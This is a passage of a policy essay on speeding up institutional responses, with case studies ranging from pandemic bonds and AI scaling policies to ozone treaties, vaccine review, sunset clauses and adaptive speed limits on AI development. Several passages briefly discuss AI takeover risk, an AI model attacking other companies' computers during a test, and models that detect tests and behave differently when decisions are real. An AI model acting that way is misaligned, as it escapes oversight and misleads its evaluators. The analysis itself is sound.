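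China had reported 250 deaths by the start of February 2020, and Iran had reported 20 by the end of that month. By then the outbreak met the thresholds for size and spread, but the twelve-week period had almost a month left.

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency |
| 24 March | Twelve weeks have passed since the WHO learned of the outbreak |
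| 31 March | Cases first meet the growth condition |
| 16 April | The company that checks the conditions reports that they have all been met |
| 27 April | The fund divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| 30 September | The last of the money has reached them |

The growth test alone added more than two weeks, because the company needed the following week's data to judge each week's growth and then three days to report. An earlier check had blocked the payment, and Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank’s pandemic* puts that first decision 122 days after the outbreak began. An infection that doubles once a week grows about 4,000-fold in twelve weeks, so a twelve-week wait is a strange condition for a fund meant to stop outbreaks early.

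The World Bank notes that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the conditions were met. That share implies a world total of about 750,000 cases, the count on 31 March. By the time of the report, the total was about 2 million. Poor countries also tested few people. Still, the epidemic reached most of them later than Europe, so money in April could have paid for oxygen and protective equipment before their worst weeks. The rules would have limited the benefit of earlier money, because they allowed no spending on preparation and excluded countries without cases.

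The trigger was strict because investors would have lost their money in a false alarm and would have demanded higher payments for a looser one. Even with the strict trigger, donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, and the poorest countries received an average of about $3 million each. Felix Stein of the University of Edinburgh told Gulf Times that even the largest possible payout would have been "too expensive, too slow and too small". The Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* argued against renewing the insurance, and the Bank let it end in July 2020. In *The future of pandemic financing*, Meenan views the idea more favorably than the design, noting that the payout exceeded the public money invested.

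The fund also had a cash reserve that a committee could spend at its discretion. In 2018 and 2019, the committee sent $61.4 million to fight Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the money moved within days of approval. The committee was thus faster than the automatic rule. It would also have been more useful against an unforeseen disease, because the bonds paid out only for a fixed list of virus families.

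### Safety promises by AI developers

AI companies have written trigger rules for themselves, promising to add safeguards, and in some cases to stop, if their models reach a stated level of ability. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set levels of capability and the protections each would require, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company promised to pause training more capable models if those protections weren't ready.

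Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, whether the company must delay a highly capable model depends on its rivals.

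| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| Anything else | To consider a pause, with no commitment |

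A close race with one careless rival falls in the last row, where a company also has the most reason to cut corners. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This may well be true, but it was foreseeable in 2023. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the original policy read as unconditional and that making it conditional is a massive change.

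OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains a similar exception, which lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to say so publicly and to remain more protective than that developer. Both companies can also rewrite their policies, whereas the investors in the pandemic bonds couldn't change the conditions in March 2020 to protect their money. Anthropic needs only its board's approval, after consulting a trust it set up to oversee its mission.

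Anthropic concedes that its most demanding threshold, which concerns AI that automates research, "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the threshold in both April and July 2026. The company counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, to two years' progress in one, plausibly because of automation. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress from getting any faster.

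Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires a public outside review if a report covers a model beyond the research threshold and leaves out important information. The trust can also request a public or private review of any report. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and in a public review they publish their own conclusions.

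A test of this arrangement came in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August report on the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing with the US financial regulator in which the company bases the declaration on its expectations for future models and its overall progress. The company did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was unsure.

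Acting on a forecast improves on the pandemic bonds, which paid only after the growth had shown up in two weeks of data. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR saw a great deal of private evidence, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping other developers, and METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to security projects, closer monitoring and outside review, but not to a pause.

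A list of triggers can include only the dangers its writers foresaw. The policy's four thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons (two levels), misaligned AI in important settings, and automated research. None covers codebreaking, in which the company's unreleased models made discoveries serious enough to report to the US government.

### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

Legislators can also settle the aim and limits of a policy, then let a smaller or faster body update the details. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is the best-known success. An ordinary change to a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years. Under the Protocol, member countries can instead "adjust" the timetable for any chemical already on its list. They must first seek consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities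 of both the developing and the industrialised countries. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, about six months after the UN notifies them.

The original Montreal Protocol set modest limits because scientists had not yet established what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. They mainly suspected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. As the evidence against CFCs grew, the treaty's members tightened the limits twice in five years.

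| Meeting | Target for CFCs in industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve them by the end of the 1990s |
| London, 1990 | End them by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End them by 1996 |

At the London meeting in June 1990, the same governments used both procedures in the same week, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The adjustment of the CFC timetable took effect in March 1991. An amendment adding new chemicals had to wait for ratifications and came into force 17 months later, in August 1992, and then only for the countries that had ratified it. The faster adjustment procedure probably also made the first treaty easier to agree on, because governments that wanted deeper cuts knew they could ask for them again within a few years without starting over.

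Members have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so the voting rule has never been used to outvote anyone. It may still have encouraged reluctant governments to bargain, because they couldn't block an adjustment by holding out. It also helped that expert panels report at least every four years on the science and the available substitutes, that a fund pays many of the costs of developing countries, and that only a few companies made most of the CFCs. A similar procedure for fossil fuels would face much stronger opposition.

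The power to adjust covers only substances already on the list. Controlling the invented solvent from the start of this discussion would require an amendment, however dangerous the solvent was. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs, don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments first proposed controlling them under the Protocol in 2009 and agreed to do so in 2016, in an amendment that took effect in 2019.

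The European Commission has a comparable power to change the AI Act's computing threshold. Before doing so or adding other indicators, it has to consult experts from the member states. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. This is much faster than passing the original Act, which took 39 months.

The officials have less freedom than that comparison suggests. They can change which models face the stricter duties, but they can't create new duties. If courts decide that the research exemption covers models that attack other companies during tests, the Commission can't remove the exemption by changing a numerical threshold and would have to propose another law.

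### Rolling review of COVID-19 vaccines

Much of the time between a decision and its effects is spent on tasks done one after another, some of which could overlap. Medicines regulators normally start their assessment only after a company has finished its trials and submitted a complete application. The European Medicines Agency then takes up to 210 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. In a rolling review, the agency instead examines each batch of data as it arrives.

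Suppose a company has its laboratory results now and will have its manufacturing data in two months and its trial results in four, and a regulator needs a month to assess each batch. The regulator does three months of work in either case, but it finishes in five months if it assesses each batch as it arrives, rather than seven if it waits for all three.

The European Medicines Agency began reviewing the vaccine from BioNTech and Pfizer on 6 October 2020, starting with laboratory data. The companies applied formally on 30 November, and the agency recommended approval on 21 December. The review took 11 weeks in total, but only three after the application, because most of the work had already been done.

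The evidence was also strong. Of the roughly 43,000 people in the main trial, 170 caught COVID-19 after the vaccine was expected to have taken effect. Of these, 162 had received a placebo and eight had received the vaccine, so the vaccine group had 95% fewer cases. The trial reached this number of cases in under four months partly because infections were common that autumn. A trial of the same size against a rare disease could have taken years.

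Starting work on a vaccine's review or purchase before its trials finish wastes money if the vaccine fails. The European Medicines Agency began a rolling review of CureVac's vaccine in February 2021, and the company withdrew it that October after a trial showed only 48% efficacy. Governments also paid for doses before they knew which vaccines would work. This waste is easy to justify when each week of delay leads to thousands of deaths, but regulators can't give every new medicine this much attention.

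Some tasks can't overlap because their results depend on time passing. A four-month trial can't show what a vaccine does after two years, and rare heart inflammation in young men became apparent only in 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated. Because this evidence was not yet available, the European approval was conditional. It had to be renewed each year, and the companies had to keep supplying data until it became a standard approval in 2022.

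### Encryption standards that were ready early

Preparation saves the most time when it starts before anyone knows when the emergency will come. Large quantum computers could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. The US standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016, when nobody had built a quantum computer capable of this. NIST accepted 69 proposals for the first round and published three finished standards in August 2024.

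Those eight years included a lot of useful deliberation. NIST invited researchers to attack the candidates, and in 2022 they broke two that had survived for years. Breaking Rainbow took a weekend on a laptop, and breaking SIKE took about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had chosen in 2018, browsers and banks around the world might have ended up using one of them.

The emergency that came was a different one. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The new standards rely on different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. Three days earlier, the US government had urged organisations to switch faster. *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) records the support of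 eight large technology companies. Without finished standards, the government would have had to warn everyone about a weakness before there was an agreed replacement.

Organizations can take years to adopt a standard after it becomes available. This one had been available for 28 months, and Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. That they could move the date up so far suggests that the old timetable reflected priorities more than technical limits. New encryption also can't protect messages that someone copied under the old encryption and kept to decode later.

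Preparations for quantum computers also protected against discoveries by AI, but this was partly luck. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 Claude found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. No working system relied on HAWK, so nobody lost anything. But the attack shows that a defence against one expected threat can fail against another, which is a good reason to prepare several replacements based on different mathematics and to build software that can change its encryption easily.

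### Do expiry dates lead to real reviews?

A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This should reduce the harm from mistakes, since a bad law ends by default. If a bad law does 2 units of harm a month and legislators review it properly after a year, it does 24 units in total. But if each annual review has only a one-in-four chance of catching the mistake, the law lasts four years on average and does 96 units of harm.

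Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators obtain business records in terrorism cases, went through both kinds of review. Unlike most of the Act's surveillance provisions, it still had an expiry date after 2006, and Congress extended it repeatedly, including three times between early 2010 and mid-2011. Many of the legislators who voted to renew it did not know that officials were secretly using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls.

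Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the collection in June 2013. A government oversight board later found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then passed a law ending the bulk collection. Congress let what remained of the power expire in March 2020.

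The sunset clause mattered in 2015 because supporters of the programme needed a new vote to keep it running and couldn't simply block reform. But the clause had achieved little while legislators lacked the facts. A sunset clause works better when an independent evaluation is due before the vote.

Legislators also need time and a real choice when they review a measure. The UK's Coronavirus Act of 2020 required the House of Commons to vote every six months on keeping its temporary powers. At the first review, that September, members had 90 minutes to debate and could only accept or reject the powers as a whole. They voted 330 to 24 to keep the powers. In the United States, Congress created a temporary tax credit for company research in 1981 and extended it about 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. Businesses that benefit from a measure have a strong reason to lobby for its renewal,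 and few other people notice that it is about to expire.

Regular reviews of public agencies have also had mixed results. In a survey published in 1990, the political scientist Richard Kearney found that 36 US states had adopted sunset laws for agencies since 1976 and that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. Texas has kept its system, in which a permanent commission with its own staff studies each agency before the legislature votes. The state has abolished dozens of agencies and changed many more. No one knows what would have happened in these cases without the expiry dates, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the reviews with staff and evidence behind them seem to have accomplished the most.

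An expiry date on a policy does little good if the first mistake is irreversible. It can also let a good policy lapse, because opponents only have to prevent a renewal vote. When nobody foresaw the danger, legislators may not know how soon they will learn more about it, and a date that is too early forces them to vote again on the same evidence.

### A faster procedure with minimum standards

In an article for GreenDeal-NET, Lea Schewe, Simon Otto and Sebastian Oberthür propose that the European Commission decide now which steps it may skip when it is in a hurry. They are responding to the Commission's habit of skipping steps in the name of urgency, which the European Ombudsman had found to be maladministration.

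The Commission could use a faster procedure for narrow revisions of existing technical laws and for initiatives that aren't legislation. It could use the procedure for other proposals only in emergencies listed beforehand, such as a war or a major financial crisis, and would have to justify its use publicly so that others could challenge it. It would also have to write a short impact assessment, announce a call for evidence in advance, keep that call open for at least ten days, and consult a balanced selection of the people affected.

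Schewe and colleagues also want the Commission to replace its scattered consultations, citizens' panels and "strategic dialogues" with one system. It would have common standards for who takes part, what information they get, how they discuss it and how the Commission explains its use of their views. They reason that people can respond within ten days only if they already know where and how to do so. Weekly meetings gave the fast computer companies the same advantage.

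The short assessment is the part most likely to disappoint. *Speed Over Substance*, by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, finds that even the Commission's full assessments routinely omit financial analysis and the effects on small businesses and regions. EPICENTER therefore doubts that faster lawmaking would improve EU law. A short assessment could leave out even more. The phrase "narrow revision of a technical law" is also open to interpretation. The Commission might have described its 2024 farm law that way, although the changes mattered a great deal to farmers and environmental groups.

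A closed list of emergencies can omit dangers that officials didn't foresee. In 2019, most officials would have included pandemics, but probably not an AI model that breaks into other companies' computers during a test. If one did, the Commission would have to use the ordinary procedure or stretch one of the listed categories. The EU could add a category for unforeseen dangers and require the Parliament to approve its use within days, which would allow a quick start without letting the Commission alone decide what is urgent.

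## Changing relative speeds: slower technology or faster deliberation

Trigger rules, adjustable treaties and rolling reviews all take the pace of the danger as given. But an institution is too slow only relative to what it governs, so a government can gain time either by deliberating faster or by slowing the technology. If a technology doubles in power every four months and a parliament needs 24 months to pass a law, the technology will be 64 times as powerful when the law passes as it was when debate began. Cutting parliament's time to 12 months would reduce that figure to eight, as would lengthening the technology's doubling time to eight months.

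Voluntary distancing slowed the spread of COVID-19 in England in March 2020, when the doubling time of confirmed cases rose from about three and a half days to 12. Ministers then had more than three times as long to think before cases doubled again.

### A speed limit for technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the adoption of a productive technology that might prove disastrous. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe, so it is best to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

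In that model, people learn by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by doing, because some dangers appear only when a technology is widely used. In this second model, a firm decides how far to scale up the technology and cannot reverse the decision. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gives too little weight to harm, either because others bear part of it or because the firm keeps an outsized share of the gains.

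In an invented example, each unit in use is worth 1 a year to society if the technology is safe and costs 2 a year if it is dangerous. The chance that it is safe is 60%, and running ten units for a year is enough to find out. The firm bears only a quarter of any harm, so it expects to gain 0.4 a year from each unit and wants to start with 100 units.

| Policy | Society's expected gain, year one | Year two | Total |
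|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | −20 | −20 | −40 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap of 10 units, lifted after a year if the technology is safe | −2 | 52 | 50 |

The regulator caps the technology's scale at each date at the level it would choose if it ran the firm itself, using only what the regulator knows. The firm may scale up more slowly but not faster, and the cap changes as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit and prove that no tax, fixed limit or other rule gives a better worst-case result across everything the firm might know and every degree to which it might neglect harm.

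The proof starts with a firm that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. In that case, no rule can do better than the regulator running the firm itself. With the cap, the result is never worse than that. A firm that stays below the cap must have a reason, such as private bad news. Because the firm takes harm less seriously than society does, anything alarming enough to slow it also gives society good reason to want it slowed. In the example, a firm that privately discovers the danger before it starts will stay out of the market, which saves society a loss of 40.

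Some other rules match this guarantee, but a regulator would later want to change them. For example, a rule could pay the firm a bonus for growing to the cap. If the firm hesitated at five units, it might have seen something worrying, and a regulator free to reconsider would cancel the bonus rather than push the firm to grow. A firm that expected such changes could also time its growth to influence the next version of the rule. Under the adaptive cap alone, the regulator never finds a revision that would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has both this property and the guarantee, provided that the technology has a finite number of levels. The property is useful for legislatures, which usually can't bind their successors.

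The model has one firm and assumes that the regulator can see how far the firm has scaled and can stop it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, they thought that the 2023 call for a pause in large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight and that society might still be some way from needing any limit.

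### When extra time lowers the risk

A slowdown can also make the technology safer by giving researchers more time, but only if their research works. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows how productive safety research is.

Gan's main scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a research group that makes forecasts about AI. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly all mental work, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it during that time. The regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe at about 5% across three companies. It also promises not to delay any stage of development by more than 12 months, because a rival would need about that long to catch up.

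Without any new safety knowledge, just operating the last model would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, and that research were as productive as in Gan's baseline, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them about 17. The company has 30 months, so it can finish in time only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the baseline. Below that level, the company can't keep both promises under any rule.

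Gan then describes a policy that can keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the baseline. For a year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path, a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so development takes an eighth of the company's computers instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Value of services lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe |
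|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | None | 75% |
| Learn for a year, then put all spare computing into safety | 69% | 13% | 8% |
| Same policy | 100% | 13% | 2% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare computing with customers | 100% | 4.1% | 8% |

The cautious version gives customers nothing for 30 months, which few companies or governments would tolerate. The cost in the last row is lower because the regulator already knows that productivity is at least as high as the baseline. Measuring how well safety research works could therefore save a lot of money as well as lives, although Gan notes that nobody has done it.

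Slowing down can also raise the risk. In Gan's model, each step to a stronger AI model adds some danger, and so does each month that a dangerous model is running. A slower company takes the same steps but spends more months with each model. If safety research achieved nothing, restricting capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers use AI models that are 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

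The effect of a pause also depends on when it begins. With the usual spending on safety, a short pause lowers the risk if it begins before about month 16 of the 18 and raises it if it begins later. A regulator might want to wait for stronger models that are better at safety research, but waiting helps only under fairly special conditions. If research became three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge went out of date, the best time to begin a year's pause would be in the tenth month. Even then, waiting would lower the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing at the start.

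These figures follow from one group's judgements and aren't estimates of the real risk. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk wouldn't change the 57% and 69% thresholds, because Gan lowers the monthly cap along with it. Even under the monthly cap, a company that ran at the limit for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that the company obeys.

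Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic about what researchers could do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gan treats this as a reason for hope, but not as an estimate regulators can rely on.

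### Who would set the limit, and who would obey it

Limiting the speed of a technology requires a decision by the same institutions that are too slow to keep up with it. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the US government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. In Gan's scenario, AI takes the same amount of time to go from automating programming to outperforming top experts.

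Once a cap exists, however, a regulator that is late in revising it keeps the firm at the old level, so the public loses benefits instead of facing a growing danger. A legislature that can set the cap in time might then take longer over its other decisions. The regulator might also be too timid to ever raise the cap, since people would blame it for a disaster but rarely notice a missing invention.

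It also has to have something to measure. Gan lists what a regulator would need to observe under several proposals:

| Limit | What the regulator has to observe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing for customers and safety research | How the company classifies its computing |
| Full pause | That no computing trains or improves models |
| Delay before new models may do AI research | Which model the researchers are using |
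| Cap on monthly risk | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

Inspectors can count chips, but they may struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A cap on risk addresses the danger most directly but is the hardest to check. A general limit on capability growth would also be hard to check, because test scores can jump while the underlying ability rises steadily.

Companies can slow AI development without a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits on AI improving itself, though Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has meanwhile promised that for 14 days after training each new leading model, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require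 a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which reaches the lower end of the year or two that Amodei says would help. The real delay would be smaller in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model. A waiting period is a short version of the rule about old models that Gan tested. When Gan varied the assumptions about safety research, the effect of that rule ranged from a 12-point rise in risk to a 36-point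 fall.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A limit that slows everyone equally protects whoever is ahead, and Amodei himself lists as a benefit that companies could slow down without sacrificing commercial advantage. His interest in the outcome is a good reason for someone else to set the limit, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong, and Amodei does ask governments to make the rules binding.

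Foreign rivals are harder to constrain. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country's advantage at four to eight months and thinks a rival would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. A slowdown longer than that would require an agreement and a way to check compliance. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while continuing to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips. The restrictions allow more time for a slowdown, but they may also make China less willing to cooperate.

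Delay also causes deaths. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would cause 30 million deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone alive would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Gan's successful policies lower it by far more than that, but a slowdown that achieved nothing would still cause 30 million deaths.

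A government can reduce this drawback by slowing the dangerous part of the technology and speeding up the useful part. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts that legislation is often slow for good reasons but worries that drug regulators will hold back AI's benefits. A drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the American or European system, which was designed on the assumption that most candidates will fail. He suggests that regulators decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests and dosing trials, so that there is no delay once the simulations work.

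### Forecasts and summaries

AI might also help institutions think faster. The evidence has changed most in forecasting. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. No AI had won it before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points, which on Metaculus's logarithmic scale means they gave what actually happened about 1.2 times the probability that the bots did.

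A health ministry could use such bots to update hundreds of forecasts every morning, including forecasts of what would happen if it waited another month. That would help most with recognition, the stage at which the British government lost the month of February 2020. But bots working from case counts three weeks old would probably have been misled too. The contest could test the bots' accuracy because its questions had answers within months, but nobody can check in the same way whether a bot is good at estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Ten bots built on a few similar models may also share mistakes, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent people.

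AI can summarise existing evidence much faster than people. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, used AI to repeat and update 12 medical reviews in two days, a job they estimated would normally take about 12 years of work. When choosing which studies to include, their system found 96.7% of the relevant ones, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers. In the earlier model, this raises the learning rate, so a government could make better decisions sooner, but only if the evidence already exists.

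A fast summary can still make a limited finding look general. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten AI models. The odds that a summary stated its conclusions too broadly were almost five times as high for AI as for human writers. A minister with an hour to read is unlikely to notice that a summary has changed "this drug helped the patients in the trial" to "this drug helps patients". The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

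### Finding common ground

Better information doesn't settle disagreements about values or who should pay. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Small groups in the UK wrote their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafted group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward those it expected the group to rank highest. Members criticised the leading statement, and the AI revised it.

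The studies involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. On an evenly divided question, that is like four people in a hundred changing sides. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI would outperform a professional mediator. The AI also did not check whether anyone's claims were true.

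Later work has tried harder cases. Fish and colleagues, in *Generative Social Choice*, used a language model to write five statements representing the range of American opinion on abortion policy. In a trial with 100 representative US residents, 84 felt the statements represented them excellently or exceptionally. Konya and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders*, worked with around 138 people from civil society during the war in Gaza. The process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side supported.

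The second result is impressive given the circumstances, but the participants were already working for peace, and the process lasted from April to July 2024. These studies measured agreement and satisfaction, and none tested whether the groups made better decisions. A mediator could reduce accuracy, because if one model summarises the evidence, advises the members and drafts the compromise, its mistakes, like the vivid clue that all five inspectors heard, affect every vote.

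### Representatives that act at machine speed

Some researchers want AI to act for citizens as well as advise them. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, expect AI systems to operate much faster than human regulators can respond. In one example, a company's AI secures permits for a building project that displaces many people before they can react through democratic means. The paper proposes giving the public AI representatives, which would negotiate limits on such a project in real time and record their reasons for people to audit.

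A representative of this kind has to know what its constituents would want in a case they have never considered. Edelman and colleagues reject guesses based only on past preferences, because such guesses lack accountability and assume that people never change their minds. They favour models of the values behind people's preferences. In one method, an AI interviews people about a difficult choice and asks what they would pay attention to. Asked how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, someone might begin with a rule from the Bible and then decide that it mattered most for the girl to talk to experienced people she trusted. Participants then judge which of two values is the wiser guide in a given situation, and a computer combines these judgements into a map called a moral graph.

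In a test on a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won. That is encouraging, but the test was about what a chatbot should say, and agreeing that such a process is fair is a much smaller step than consenting to let software bargain over one's home. Edelman and colleagues describe these models of value as mostly theoretical and list as an open question how such representatives could stay legitimate while working too fast for people to supervise.

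If a representative makes 1,000 decisions a day and 99% of them match what its constituents would have wanted, it makes about 300 mistakes a month. An official who spent ten minutes checking each decision would need about 167 hours to check one day's work. Officials could use samples and audits to find patterns of error, but usually only after the decisions had taken effect.

In the example of the building project, the government could also defend itself much more simply by requiring 60 days' notice, since the company's AI can win permits in an afternoon only if the permit office agrees to work that fast. Edelman and colleagues warn that countries that keep to human timetables may lose some of AI's advantages and struggle to compete. This is a fair point about routine permits, but a weak reason to hurry a decision that displaces thousands of people. Machine-speed representatives make more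 sense when a danger requires an immediate response, such as a fast cyberattack. Even then, it would be safer to let them halt something for a few days but not approve anything permanent, since people could still reverse a halt.

### What stays slow

Even excellent AI tools would shorten only some parts of a response. The French citizens' convention and the law that followed took 22 months, of which the citizens used less than nine. If AI had halved their share, the total would have fallen by about a fifth. Ministries and parliament took the remaining months, and they wanted something different from what the citizens had proposed.

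The time citizens needed to deliberate was also harder to shorten than it looks. AI can condense a thousand pages into two, but someone who learned in October that their view of heat pumps was wrong may need weeks of argument and second thoughts before voting for compulsory insulation. Consent also takes time, because people affected by a decision have to hear about it, work out what it means for them and find others who object. Even if a computer can read the replies to a ten-day consultation in ten minutes, people still need time to do these things before they reply.

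Hamilton feared that a governor with a council could always blame the council, and a minister with an AI adviser can blame the adviser in the same way. The minister can be held accountable for accepting a recommendation only if they had enough time to understand it and could have rejected it. If the adviser produces recommendations faster than the minister can evaluate them, the minister's approval is only a formality.

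Building trust in the tools also takes time. It takes about 130 cases to distinguish a forecaster who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. Bots can build that record in one summer of ordinary questions, far faster than any human adviser could. But developers replace their models every few months, and a good record for one model is weaker evidence about the next. A model that can detect tests may also behave differently when the decision is real.
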